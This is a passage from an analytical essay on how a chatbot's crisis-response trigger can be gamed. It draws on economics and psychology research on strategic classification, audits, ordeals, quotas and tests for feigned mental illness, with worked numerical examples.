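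This version of the theorem assumes that lying has no downside and that people lie whenever they benefit from it. If most users refuse to lie, a rule that liars could easily game can do better than a rule that nobody can game, because the second rule would treat everyone alike.

### A classifier that expects people to adjust

Computer scientists have treated the problem as choosing a classifier before people react to it. In the version by Hardt and colleagues, there are two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which outputs 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant has true features x and changes them to y to maximise f(y) − c(x, y), where c is the cost of the change. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant changes their features only if that brings acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that f(y) is the correct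 classification of x, so it should anticipate these changes when choosing f.

For example, suppose a trigger scores conversations from 0 to 100, and the users in danger are exactly those who would score 50 or more if they wrote naturally. Suppose also that the response is worth the effort of raising a score by 20 points, so users exaggerate only if they need fewer than 20. With a threshold of 50, everyone with a natural score of 31 or more gets the response. The best threshold is 69, which classifies every user correctly, because a user at 50 needs 19 more points and will exaggerate, while a user at 49 needs 20 and won't. But everyone in danger with a natural score from 50 to 68 then has to exaggerate to get the response.

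Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can bring Jury arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when the cost of a change depends on the difference between a value assigned to the new features and a value assigned to the old ones. For costs in general, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable. On data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming, although their estimate of the spammers' costs was only roughly right.

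The basic model assumes that people know the rule exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops that assumption and lets them estimate the rule from examples. Keeping the rule secret can then hurt the designer. According to *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022), a designer who doesn't know which examples people have seen can mispredict their reactions so badly that learning fails completely.

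### Why an easily faked signal gets less weight

In the example, everyone could exaggerate by the same amount, and the company could correct for it by moving the bar. It can't do this if some people exaggerate much more than others. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a designer who gives each person a response y based on a signal x:

x = η + mβγ and y = βx + β₀

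For a safety trigger, η is how serious the user's situation is, as their words would show it if nothing were at stake. γ is how readily a person games the rule, and m is how easy the signal is to manipulate. The company chooses β, the weight it puts on the user's words, and β₀ is a constant that corrects for average exaggeration. The company wants y to match η, but the larger β is, the more people exaggerate.

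In Frankel and Kartik's main numerical example, m and both variances are 1, and γ is unrelated to η. With the best constant, the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴.

| Weight on the signal | How a company might arrive at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It ignores the words | 1.00 |
| 1 | It keeps the weight that was right before anyone gamed it | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | It retrains on new data until the weight settles | 0.32 |
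| 0.59 | It allows for the effect of the weight on gaming | 0.29 |

A company that trains its trigger on conversations from before there was a reward, and never updates the weight, does no better here than one that ignores the words. If it retrains on the gamed data, it gets a weight of 0.5. People then game the trigger less, so the next retraining gives 0.8 and the one after that 0.61. With further retraining, the weight settles at 0.68.

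Setting the weight slightly below 0.68 improves accuracy. At 0.68 the rule fits the data as well as it can, so a small reduction barely worsens the fit, while the drop in gaming makes the data more informative. But the company has to commit to the lower weight. If it uses 0.59, the weight that best fits the resulting data will be 0.74, and an engineer who retrains the classifier in the usual way will undo the improvement.

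The best weight falls as the signal gets easier to fake. If manipulation were ten times as easy as in the example, the best weight would be about 0.16. If people in serious trouble exaggerate less than others, the best weight is higher under mild gaming, and lower under heavy gaming, than it would be if exaggeration were unrelated to how much trouble people are in.

### Who pays for the caution

If need averages 0 and γ averages 1 in the same example, someone with a need of 2 who exaggerates by the average amount gets a response suited to a need of 1.18. Someone with the same need who never exaggerates gets a response suited to 0.83, less than half of what they need, even though the rule is the most accurate one of its kind.

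*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) points out that a designer whose only tool is the classifier can only reduce the weight of a predictive but fakeable feature or discard it. Either choice hurts the honest people whom the feature would have helped. Someone who opens an account tonight and types that they want to die has no evidence beyond those words, unlike a user with a long record of distress.

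Caution also burdens some groups more than others. Milli and colleagues give the example of employers who treat grammatical errors in job applications as a sign of carelessness. Non-native speakers make such errors for another reason, so the qualified ones look less qualified than they are. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Under a simple assumption about how hard it is to raise a score, the gap in burden between the two groups widened as the lender required a higher score.

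Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, consider groups that differ in how hard they find gaming. Suppose that in the 100-point example, fluent writers find it worthwhile to raise their scores by up to 19 points, and less fluent writers by only 9. With the bar at 69, the trigger misses less fluent writers in danger whose natural scores are 50 to 59. With the bar at 59, it catches everyone in danger but also accepts fluent writers with natural scores of 40 to 49, who are not in danger. A bar of 64 produces some of both errors. Hu and colleagues prove that in their model the designer's best classifier always errs against the group that finds gaming harder and in favour of the other.

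Making gaming easier for the disadvantaged group may not help that group. Suppose the company considers missed cases much worse than false alarms and sets the bar at 59. It then publishes sample phrases that let less fluent writers raise their scores as easily as fluent ones. A bar of 69 now sorts everybody correctly, so the company moves it there. A less fluent writer at 55 previously had to add 4 points, which took effort worth 0.4 of the response's value. Now the writer has to add 14 points, which takes effort worth 0.7 of that value. Fluent writers in danger also have to exaggerate more, and fluent writers at 40 to 49 lose the response. Hu and colleagues find that a subsidy can leave both groups worse off and benefit only whoever sets the bar.

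Milli and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a rule for accuracy alone. In one of their examples, an organisation distributes aid after a disaster. People who need the aid may find it very hard to prove their need, while successful fakers use up supplies that others are waiting for. They recommend setting the bar between the level that ignores gaming and the level that is most accurate once people game it. A crisis service with few counsellors faces much the same choice.

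### When users want the classifier to be right

Some people adjust their words for legitimate reasons. Levanon and Rosenfeld study settings in which users want correct predictions, as users of search engines and recommendation systems usually do. They call incentives aligned if some classifier makes no more errors after users adjust their features than the best classifier would make if nobody did. In one of their models, each user has an imperfect idea of the right answer and changes their features to steer the classifier towards it. These changes can make predictions more accurate because they add what users know about themselves to the system's information about people in general.

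A safety trigger has aligned users when v(F) is negative and v(N) is positive. Someone who writes, as a figure of speech, that an exam makes them want to die doesn't want a crisis response and can explain that they don't mean it literally. Someone who does mean it and would welcome help can say so more plainly. GPT-4o users who were only being affectionate would also have welcomed a more accurate trigger. Users can misjudge their own danger, so the company can't simply do what they say, but their corrections are still informative.

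Levanon and Rosenfeld argue that a system with aligned users should explain clearly how its classifier works, so that users can make useful adjustments. For a safety trigger, the value of that openness depends on whether people in need want the response. If they dread it, they can use the explanation to avoid the phrases that set off the trigger, and they can add "just a figure of speech" as easily as the student with the exam can.

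## Theory: audits, waiting, restricted benefits and quotas

A company that can't tell from users' words who is in danger can still influence who claims to be. It can check some claims, make claiming slow or tedious, offer help that fakers don't want, or limit how often each user may claim. Economists have studied all four methods, mostly in insurance, law enforcement and welfare.

### Checking some of the claims

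In an *audit*, the company checks, with some probability, whether a report is true. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked when such a check is worth its cost. In one version of his model, an insured person knows how much he has lost, but the insurer can find out only through a costly check. Every unchecked report must then bring the same payment, because otherwise he would make whichever unchecked report paid most. Under the best contract, the insurer checks him only when he reports a large loss. He claims nothing for a small loss, which is how Townsend explains insurance deductibles.

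For a safety trigger, this means that a company needn't check people who ask for nothing special, and that it shouldn't tie a benefit to a claim if checking the claim costs more than the benefit is worth. Audits don't catch people who conceal danger, because those people make no claim to check.

Townsend's basic contract requires a check on every report of a large loss, but he then shows that checking only some of these reports can be better. In his example, a liar who is caught ends up with nothing, which is so much worse than the result of being honest that people wouldn't lie even if they had a small chance of escaping the check. The two sides can therefore skip some checks and save the cost, and they can skip more when the outcome for a caught liar is worse.

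Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. Suppose the police catch an offender with probability p and the punishment is equivalent to a fine of f. If he cares only about the average result, he compares his gain with pf. A 50% chance of a $100 fine then deters him as much as a 1% chance of a $5,000 fine, and the second needs far fewer police. Becker concluded that, for such offenders, society would lose least by lowering p almost to zero and raising f to match.

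Becker didn't think most offenders were like this. People with experience in the courts generally believe that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. In his theory, that would mean offenders like taking risks, and rare, harsh punishments deter such people less than frequent, mild ones with the same average. In a later lecture, he added that the state should also consider how likely it is to punish innocent people, which is the main difficulty with safety triggers.

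### When faking stops paying

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add audits to the problem of choosing a classifier. Their company decides how much weight to give each feature of an applicant. It also chooses a probability pⱼ of detecting a fake of feature j, and a penalty. Acceptance is worth u₊ to the applicant, rejection is worth 0, and getting caught is worth u₋, which is zero or less. A faker who gets caught therefore loses Δ = u₊ − u₋, which consists of the benefit and any penalty on top. Nobody fakes feature j if

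pⱼΔ ≥ Dⱼ

where Dⱼ is the gaming rent from faking that feature, here the cost of the cheapest honest way to qualify minus the cost of the fake. If the honest way costs more than acceptance is worth, the applicant's alternative is to give up, and the rent is u₊ minus the cost of the fake.

In one example, a loan applicant is one point short of acceptance. He could gain the point by raising his income, earning a credential, or overstating his income or assets. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so the difference, Δ, is 2.

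| Way to gain the point | Cost with no checks | Cost with 5% detection | Cost with 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income honestly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With 5% detection he fakes his assets, and with 40% he earns the credential. The rents are 0.4 for assets and 0.3 for income, so detection rates of 20% and 15% would be enough, but the lender has to cover both. If it raised detection to 40% for assets and left income at 5%, he would fake his income instead, at a cost of 0.4. A chatbot user who can invent chest pains as easily as suicidal thoughts can likewise switch to whichever claim is checked less. When people have several overlapping ways to fake and the company can make only a fixed number of checks, finding the best way to distribute them is NP-hard, so no known method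 is fast for every large case.

Audits are most valuable when there is a limit to how strong a claim can be. Requiring a stronger claim, as in the 100-point example, no longer separates genuine applicants from the rest once everyone can type the strongest possible one. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti describe such a case, in which at most half of the applicants are genuine. Without audits, the company can do no better than refuse everyone, but perfect, free audits let it accept all the genuine applicants and nobody else.

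### How much to check, and how hard to punish

Real audits also flag honest people. In the model, auditing that catches a faker with probability p wrongly flags a genuine applicant with probability αp, where α is between 0 and 1. If faking costs c and fakers have no honest way to qualify, they stop applying when p reaches (u₊ − c)/Δ. Auditing more than that only flags more genuine applicants. If p reaches u₊/(αΔ), genuine applicants stop applying too.

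Accuracy therefore peaks at the lowest level of auditing that deters faking, provided that deterring fakers raises accuracy more than false accusations lower it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that welfare peaks at the same level under a similar condition, since harm to the falsely accused is another reason not to audit more.

This assumes that all fakers have the same amount to lose. If they don't, a uniform rate of checks deters only those with the most to lose. Someone who opened an account five minutes ago, for example, barely minds losing it. Deterring everyone may take more checks than is worthwhile, so some faking can remain even when the company has chosen the best rate.

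Frequent checks with mild penalties can deter faking as well as rare checks with harsh ones, because fakers respond only to the product pΔ. Rare checks are cheaper and wrongly turn away fewer genuine applicants. A company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations therefore prefers the harshest penalty it can impose and as few checks as possible. The model assumes that this harm, which falls on the falsely accused, grows faster than the penalty.

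To illustrate the size of the conflict with invented numbers, suppose half of 1,000 potential claimants are genuine, the gaming rent is 0.9, and α is 0.2. Audits cost 0.1p per person, and a false accusation does Δ²/2 of harm. The best choice for everyone together is then Δ = 2 with 45% detection. A company that could raise Δ to 9 would cut detection to 10%.

The number of people falsely accused would fall from 45 to 10, and the company's losses from audits and wrongly rejected applicants would fall from 90 to 20. But each accusation would do 40.5 units of harm instead of 2, so the total harm to the accused would rise from 90 to 405.

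With harm of this form, the best Δ doesn't depend on the gaming rent, so a company that makes the benefit more tempting should check more often rather than punish harder. In a simulation with 12,000 people, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti found a smaller gap between the firm's interests and society's. The best audit rate was about 80% for the firm and about 75% for society.

### Can a chatbot punish people for false claims?

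Suppose a chatbot gives a benefit worth 1 to users who say they are in danger, and faking danger reduces a user's payoff by 0.1. Other users can't get the benefit honestly, so the gaming rent is 0.9. If users who are caught only lose the benefit, Δ is 1 and the company has to detect 90% of fakes. If the company adds a penalty of 2, Δ is 3 and detecting 30% is enough.

The company could also deter faking without any audit by giving the benefit to one in ten claimants, chosen at random. A lie would then gain 0.1 on average, which equals what the liar loses by telling it. However, nine out of ten people in real danger would not get the benefit.

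If a check exposes only 60% of the fakers it examines, the company can't catch 90% of fakers even by checking every claim. It can catch the 30% needed with the penalty by checking half of the claims. But if the check also fails 10% of people who tell the truth, then out of 1,000 people in real danger who make a claim, the company would accuse 50 of lying.

The obvious penalties are suspending or banning the account, but either would cut off 50 people who may be suicidal. Refusing the benefit would also cut them off if the benefit is the help itself. A ban would be unsafe even for someone correctly found to have exaggerated, because people often feign and are ill at the same time, as Drob and colleagues stress.

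The threat also affects people whom the company never accuses. In this example, a person in danger who makes a claim has a 5% chance of being falsely accused. If a false accusation would hurt them more than 19 times as much as the benefit would help them, they are better off saying nothing. Few people would be hurt this much by an ordinary accusation, but someone who is suicidal and sensitive to rejection might be.

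Penalties that withhold crisis help are hard to defend. A company could instead impose penalties that don't affect users' safety, such as lower priority for long answers to ordinary questions. But a user who can open a new account would lose little, probably far less than 2.

Lowering the gaming rent is a better approach. Suppose anyone can buy the same benefit for 0.3. The rent falls to 0.2, and in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, where a person who gets caught ends up with nothing, detecting 20% of fakes is enough without any added penalty. In practice, a user who got caught could still buy the benefit, so he would lose only 0.3 and the company would need to detect 67% of fakes. If the price fell to 0.1, faking would save nothing and the company wouldn't need to audit.

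The model doesn't include appeals, and it assumes that people know how often the company checks. If they underestimate how often hidden checks happen, those checks deter them less than announced ones would. The main results also assume that a small lie is as easy to detect as a large one. If large lies are easier to detect, people may do better by exaggerating slightly in several ways, as someone would probably do to make a bad week look like a crisis.

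### Waiting and paperwork

An *ordeal* is a burden, such as waiting or paperwork, that claimants must bear and that benefits no one directly. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, explain how ordeals can still be useful. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 to one person and 10 to another. If claiming it requires an ordeal that each would give up 11 to avoid, only the first will claim it. His net gain is 89, and the programme stops spending money on someone who hardly needed it. They suggest that the demeaning tests and tedious procedures of many welfare programmes may serve this purpose.

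Like Spence's signals, an ordeal sorts people better if it is less burdensome for those who need the benefit more. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of a rule that Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, would cover patients' care only if they were in hospital. The rule deters people who are less ill but doesn't burden most very sick people, who would choose a hospital anyway. It can also hurt the people it should help. A little girl with viral encephalitis could have lived at home, but Medicaid would cover her only in hospital until President Reagan had the requirement waived.

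In a crisis, waiting may instead be harder on the people in need than on the impostors. A student who pretends to be in crisis to get a better essay can do something else during a half-hour wait, but someone close to suicide may find that half hour very hard to get through, and help is less useful the later it comes.

If the burden of waiting is 11 for the student and 60 for the person in crisis, the person in crisis still gains from waiting, but keeps 40 out of 100 instead of 89. If the burden on the person in crisis is more than 100, they leave too, and the company helps neither.

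People also decide whether to wait based on what they think the help is worth. Someone who is depressed may expect nothing to work, and value a conversation at 5 when it would be worth 100 to them. They would then give up when faced with an ordeal whose burden is 11, just as the student would. Paperwork can also exclude people in acute distress, who may not have the concentration it takes. Ordeals may not always exclude the people who need help most, but a company can't assume they sort people correctly without measuring who gives up.

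Some hurdles would be easier on people in danger. Asking whether they are alone or have the means to hurt themselves within reach can be part of helping them, but is a nuisance to someone who just wants an essay. The company could also provide crisis help immediately and make users wait only for the part that fakers want, such as a stronger model.

### Help that is only useful to people in need

A company can also deter fakers by restricting how the benefit can be used. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that giving poor people help in kind, such as housing or medical care, can be better than giving them cash when people in need want that help more than impostors do. Economists usually prefer cash because recipients can spend it on whatever helps them most.

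In one of their examples, a programme pays $5,000 a year to people who report an income of $1,000. The intended recipients spend $2,000 a year on cheap housing. Impostors hide another $9,000 of income and live in better housing. If the programme instead gives $3,000 in cash and $2,000 worth of the cheap housing, the intended recipients are no worse off. The impostors get housing they don't want, so cheating is worth less to them.

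Unrestricted access to a company's best model is like cash because users can use it for anything. A strong model that will discuss only the crisis is more like the cheap housing, since it is worth little to someone who wants help with programming.

The best restriction is usually somewhat tighter than recipients would choose. Nichols and Zeckhauser show this with an example of two people, one of whom can earn twice as much per hour as the other. The government wants to help the low-wage person but can observe only what people earn, so the high-wage person could work less and pose as poor. If the low-wage person chooses freely how much to earn, he earns 4.375, and the largest payment that doesn't tempt the high-wage person to pose is 1.25. If the government limits recipients' earnings to 3.6, posing becomes less attractive and the payment can rise to 1.575.

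The recipient is then better off than without the limit. A slight restriction hardly hurts him because it leaves him close to what he would have chosen, but it moves the impostor even further from what he wants.

By the same logic, people in danger might accept a conversation that focuses on their safety slightly more than they would like, if this let the company afford a better model or more of a counsellor's time. But the restrictions have to be slight, because people who would rather have the ordinary service have a reason to hide that they are in danger. Restricted help also doesn't deter people who pretend to be in danger to get attention, because it still gives them attention.

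Some evidence suggests that the trade can be worthwhile. Lieber and Lockwood (2019), in *Targeting with In-kind Transfers*, used randomised Medicaid experiments to study home care. Recipients valued the care much less than they would have valued money, but it went to a small share of eligible people, who were sicker and had fewer relatives or friends to look after them. Under a wide range of assumptions, the better targeting was worth more than the lost value.

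### Limiting how often people can claim

A quota limits how many times each person can make a claim. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, show how this can produce honest reports without checks or payments. Their mechanism applies to people who face the same kind of decision many times. Across all those decisions, each person must report each need as often as it is expected to arise.

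Suppose a user asks 20 questions a month, of which 5 are hard. A stronger model is worth 3 to him on a hard question and 1 on an easy one. If he gets it whenever he says a question is hard, he says so all 20 times. If he can say so only 5 times, using a claim on an easy question gains him 1 instead of the 3 he would get on a hard one. He therefore uses his claims on the hard questions, and the company learns which they are.

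Needs don't arrive so evenly in practice. If each question has a one in four chance of being hard, this user will have at least 8 hard questions in about one month out of ten and will have to pretend that some are easy. With 2,000 questions, the number of hard ones would rarely differ from 500 by more than 8%. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the loss caused by people's ability to lie shrinks towards zero as the number of independent decisions grows.

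The rate limit that jimrandomh proposed for escalations is a simple quota. It would limit the cost and give users a reason to save escalations for the questions that matter most to them.

Quotas work badly for emergencies. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If those weeks were spread evenly over all users, each person would have one about every 13 years. No sensible monthly or yearly allowance matches a need that rare.

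Suppose each user gets one claim a year, worth 1 if used on tonight's homework and 50 if used in a crisis. A user who thinks he has a 1% chance of a crisis that year expects to gain only 0.5 by saving the claim, so he uses it on the homework and has none left if a crisis comes.

Crises also aren't spread evenly. One person may need help every night for a month, and a quota gives the company no way to distinguish that person from a persistent liar. The company could grant extra claims to people who seem to be in real danger, but it would then have to judge their words again, which the quota was meant to avoid. Quotas are better suited to frequent, small needs, such as extra computing for hard questions.

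A company that sets quotas also has to know how often honest users need the benefit. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) reviews ways to allocate scarce resources repeatedly without payments, and notes that these usually require known patterns of need, fair shares set in advance, or the power to verify claims.

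Starting with a guess and adjusting it as claims come in can give people a reason to misreport their needs. Dai and colleagues simulated 1,000-round games using a standard method for allocating resources such as GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The method updates an internal price after each round, and agents learned to misreport their needs, which let them influence later prices. A company that raised a user's allowance whenever the user claimed more would similarly reward early exaggeration. Dai and colleagues' own mechanism gets nearly truthful reports by holding the internal prices fixed for longer periods, allocating at random in some rounds, and charging people for what they receive, though charging would hardly be suitable for a crisis service.

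### Limiting how much each person gets

When the help comes in amounts, such as minutes with a counsellor, a company can limit the amount instead of the number of claims. Suppose three users want 10, 20 and 60 minutes, and a counsellor has an hour. If the company gives everyone two-thirds of what they ask for, the user who wants 20 minutes will ask for 30. If it gives everyone what they ask for up to a cap of 25 minutes, nobody gains by lying, because people who want less than the cap already get it and people who want more can't get it by asking. The drawback is that the user who needed an hour gets only 25 minutes.

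*Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) studies this kind of rule for charities that give out supplies to one recipient after another. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the nonprofit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment in three weeks and had to rely on what hospitals and clinics said they needed. In the model, getting more than they need leaves recipients worse off than getting just enough. The charity tries to avoid meeting too small a share of anyone's need.

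Salamat and colleagues prove that with two recipients, a cap is the best incentive-compatible rule if a surplus is a small enough burden on the first recipient. If a surplus is a very large burden, a menu with a gap can do better. In one example, the first recipient can ask for any amount up to 0.071 or for exactly 0.176. A recipient who needs slightly more than 0.071 doesn't ask for 0.176 because they would have to deal with the surplus. The charity's score is 0.37 with this menu, compared with 0.35 under the best cap.

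The cap works because people don't want more than they need. This may be true of time with a counsellor, which most people eventually have enough of, but it is less true of computing power. If everybody wants as much of the strongest model as possible, everybody will ask for the full cap.

Salamat and colleagues also simulated 1,440 scenarios to measure the loss when a charity assumes everyone is honest and recipients exploit this. The loss was greatest at intermediate scarcity, averaging 36.4% when supplies covered 40% of expected need and 34.0% when they covered 60%. When supplies are very short, the charity gives little even to those who report the greatest need, so recipients gain little by exaggerating. When supplies are plentiful, everyone gets what they need by telling the truth. A crisis service with enough counsellors for about half the expected demand would therefore lose more by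 trusting every report than one with almost no counsellors or enough for everyone.

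## Experiments: telling feigned distress from real distress

An audit works only if the company can find out whether a claim is true. Nobody can observe a suicidal thought directly, so the closest thing to a check is a test for feigning. Psychologists have built many of these tests for courts, insurers and hospitals. A test with high sensitivity catches most feigners, while one with low specificity labels many people who are really ill as fakers.

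### Volunteers who pretend to be ill

Researchers seldom know for certain which patients are feigning, so many studies use a *simulation design*, in which researchers ask volunteers to fake an illness and compare their answers with those of patients or of volunteers who answer honestly. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)* (Merckelbach and Smith, 2003) tested a Dutch version of this questionnaire, which has 75 true-or-false items. Students who simulated illness scored higher than both honest volunteers and psychiatric inpatients. In pooled data from 298 people, sensitivity and specificity were both at least 90%.

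The researchers in such a study know who is lying because they told some of the volunteers to lie. But the volunteers have nothing at stake, whereas a defendant who fakes badly may go to prison and so has more reason to prepare. The volunteers also aren't in need, while much of what real feigners say is true if partial malingering is as common as clinicians think. Healthy volunteers who answer honestly have few symptoms to report, so a test can easily recognize them as honest and still fail to recognize honest answers from someone who is very ill.

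*Known-groups* studies use real defendants, claimants and patients instead. Researchers use clinicians' judgment or another test to sort them into feigners and honest people. The stakes are real, but researchers can't be sure they sorted everyone correctly.

Edens and colleagues used both designs in a 2007 study of prison inmates. Their instruments included the Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms (SIRS), often called the gold standard for detecting feigning. *Comparability of SIRS and SIRS-2 Classifications with External Response Bias Criteria* (Tylicki, 2016) reports the results. Among ordinary inmates, the SIRS flagged 90% of those instructed to feign and none of those who answered honestly. In the prison's mental health unit, it flagged 50% of the inmates whom clinicians suspected of feigning and 40% of those whom psychiatrists considered genuinely ill, so it barely distinguished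 the two groups.

The clinicians may have suspected the wrong people, so the interview could be better than these figures suggest. *Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology* (Shura, Ord and Worthen, 2021) reports a similar drop for the SIMS in the same study. The SIMS cleared 97% of the honest volunteers but only 40% of the patients.

### What feigners tend to get wrong

People who feign an illness often don't know what it is like to have it. Tylicki gives the example of someone who fakes schizophrenia by describing voices and delusions but doesn't think to mention the loss of pleasure that often comes with the illness. The SIRS has 172 items, which use several strategies to detect feigning from such mistakes.

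One way to detect feigning is to ask about *rare symptoms*, which psychiatric patients seldom report. Another is to ask about *improbable combinations*, which are common symptoms that patients rarely have together. Some questions describe symptoms so absurd that hardly anyone could have them. The interviewer also asks about the person's movements and speech, and compares the answers with what can be observed during the interview.

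Other questions cover ordinary symptoms, and the interviewer checks whether the person reports too many or describes them as too severe. In *indiscriminate endorsement*, the person says yes to almost everything on a list of 32 symptoms. The interviewer also counts how many of these the person calls unbearable, and repeats some questions later to see whether the answers change. The SIRS classifies a person as feigning if one of its eight main scales is in the "definite" range or three are in the "probable" range.

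All these strategies require many answers from the same person. Someone who types "I want to kill myself tonight" into a chatbot has reported one symptom, which is neither rare among people in crisis nor improbable. A faker who says nothing more has made none of the mistakes that the SIRS is designed to detect.

The strategies also seem to work better for some illnesses than for others. The SIMS caught about nine in ten volunteers in most of the student studies that Shura and colleagues list, several of which tested feigned psychosis. But when students feigned depression, anxiety or attention deficit disorder in a 2020 study by Grant and colleagues, it caught only 52% at the lower of its two usual cutoffs and 36% at the higher. Despair is closer to depression than to psychosis, so the 2020 study may better indicate how well such a questionnaire would catch people who fake a crisis.

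### How accurate the main instruments are

The best pooled figures for a single instrument are for the Miller Forensic Assessment of Symptoms Test (M-FAST), a short screening interview. *A Meta-Analysis of the Miller Forensic Assessment of Symptoms Test (M-FAST)* (Detullio, Messer and colleagues, 2019) found an average sensitivity of 83% and specificity of 85% across 12 research reports. Overall, feigners scored 2.26 standard deviations above comparison groups. The gap was 3.82 in studies from the test's development but 2.03 in independent studies, so the independent studies are the better guide.

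In real use, the M-FAST may catch far fewer feigners. *The Miller Forensic Assessment of Symptoms Test (M-FAST) in Veterans* found a sensitivity of 24%, even with a lower cutoff than the manual recommends. The study had no independent evidence of who was feigning and used two scales of a personality questionnaire as its standard, so some of the apparent misses may be disagreements between tests.

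The main review of the SIRS is Green and Rosenfeld's *Evaluating the Gold Standard*, which covers 26 studies. Research since the original validation found higher sensitivity but lower specificity than the manual had reported. The interview classified simulators more accurately than people actually suspected of feigning, and it wrongly flagged genuine patients more often than people who weren't patients. One would expect both differences if simulation studies make the task too easy.

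A revised version, the SIRS-2, came out in 2010. Its developers had found that the original flagged too many trauma patients as feigning, especially those with dissociative symptoms such as feeling detached from themselves. They kept the same questions but made that classification harder to reach.

The SIRS-2 appears to miss more feigners than the original SIRS. Palo Alto University's *SIRS-2 Not as Useful as SIRS for Identifying Feigned Psychopathology* summarises a 2016 study by Tarescavage and Glassmire of defendants in a high-security psychiatric hospital. Other tests had marked 39 of them as probable feigners. The SIRS identified 34 of the 39 and the SIRS-2 identified 21, mainly because it classified many of the others as indeterminate. Another study, cited in *Indicators to distinguish symptom accentuators from symptom producers*, found that the revision raised specificity only from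 92.0% to 94.3% and lowered sensitivity among forensic patients from 47.4% to 36.8%.

The SIMS has the opposite weakness. Van Impelen, Merckelbach and colleagues (2014) pooled 31 studies in *The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)* and concluded that the SIMS catches feigners well but has substandard specificity. They warned that it may overestimate feigning in people with schizophrenia, intellectual disability or seizures with a psychological cause. According to Puente-López, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Symptom Overreporting in the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)*, the 2014 review found sensitivities of 87% to 100% and specificities of 60% to 93%, mostly in simulation studies and forensic assessments. In clinical patients, specificity was only 37% to 59%.

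Those last figures rest on the assumption that all the patients were honest, which Puente-López and colleagues reject. They combined data on 8,844 patients whom clinicians had assessed outside any legal case, and estimated that 36% scored above the usual cutoff of 16. If none of the patients were feigning, the specificity would be 64%. But some may have exaggerated to get a benefit, and others may have answered carelessly. In four out of five samples, it was unclear from the reports whether the researchers had excluded people with something to gain. The rate also varied so much that anything from 9% to 76% would be plausible in a new setting.

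Raising the cutoff wrongly flags fewer honest patients but misses more feigners. Shura and colleagues report a simulation study of 107 psychiatric inpatients in which a cutoff of 14 gave a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 28%. With a cutoff of 44, sensitivity fell to 60% and specificity rose to 98%.

### Coaching and human judgment

The experiments suggest that knowing about an illness helps feigners surprisingly little on these tests. Jelicic and colleagues ran five studies of the SIMS between 2006 and 2013 in which some feigners had coaching, basic knowledge of mental illness or professional expertise in psychiatry. The test still caught 89% to 98% of feigners and flagged no honest volunteers. Van Impelen and colleagues also judged the SIMS fairly robust to coaching, and *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* cites research that found the SIRS hard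 to coach against.

Knowing the symptoms of psychosis doesn't tell a person how the test works, but someone who has learned that the SIMS includes symptoms almost nobody has can deny the strange ones. The volunteers in these studies also had less help than people have now, when anyone can ask a language model to write a plausible account and remove details that sound wrong. Coaching may also work better on a chatbot than on these questionnaires, because the chatbot reads only what the user chooses to write.

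Clinicians who rely on their own judgment have trouble too. In artificial tests, psychologists were 62% accurate at spotting lies, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Bellman and colleagues describe conflicting evidence on whether trained evaluators can be fooled. Cornell and Hawk thought they could not be, but later studies found that people who had stayed in psychiatric wards could feign psychosis credibly.

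Some rules of thumb are also out of date. Many professionals still assume that genuine hallucinated voices are loud, clear, negative and intermittent, and that they seem to come from outside the head. Hallucinations vary much more than that, so a patient whose voices don't fit the description may appear to be faking.

Experts who already suspect someone of faking may not be reassured as much as they should be when that person passes a symptom validity test. Niesten, Merckelbach and colleagues, in *Experts' failure to consider the negative predictive power of symptom validity tests*, point out that passing is evidence of honesty and should reduce suspicion. Suppose 40% of claimants are faking and a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Only 13% of those who pass are faking, so an expert who remains as suspicious as before is ignoring the result.

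### Asking for details that someone could check

Interviewers using the *verifiability approach* look for details that someone could check, such as a doctor's appointment or a conversation with a named person, rather than for strange symptoms. Liars tend to avoid these details because checking them could expose the lie. The interviewer explains this before the person gives an account. The explanation should help honest people more than liars, because honest people have more real details to add.

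*Detecting Malingered COVID-19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* (Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci, 2026) tested this on 410 people in Italy. Half had had COVID-19 and half said they had not. Everyone wrote an email asking a doctor for a sick-leave certificate, and the second group made up their illness. The researchers told about half of each group that someone might check the details. Coders then counted the details without knowing which group each writer belonged to.

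| Group | Details per email | Checkable details | Average share checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, warned of checks | 25.3 | 11.0 | 48% |
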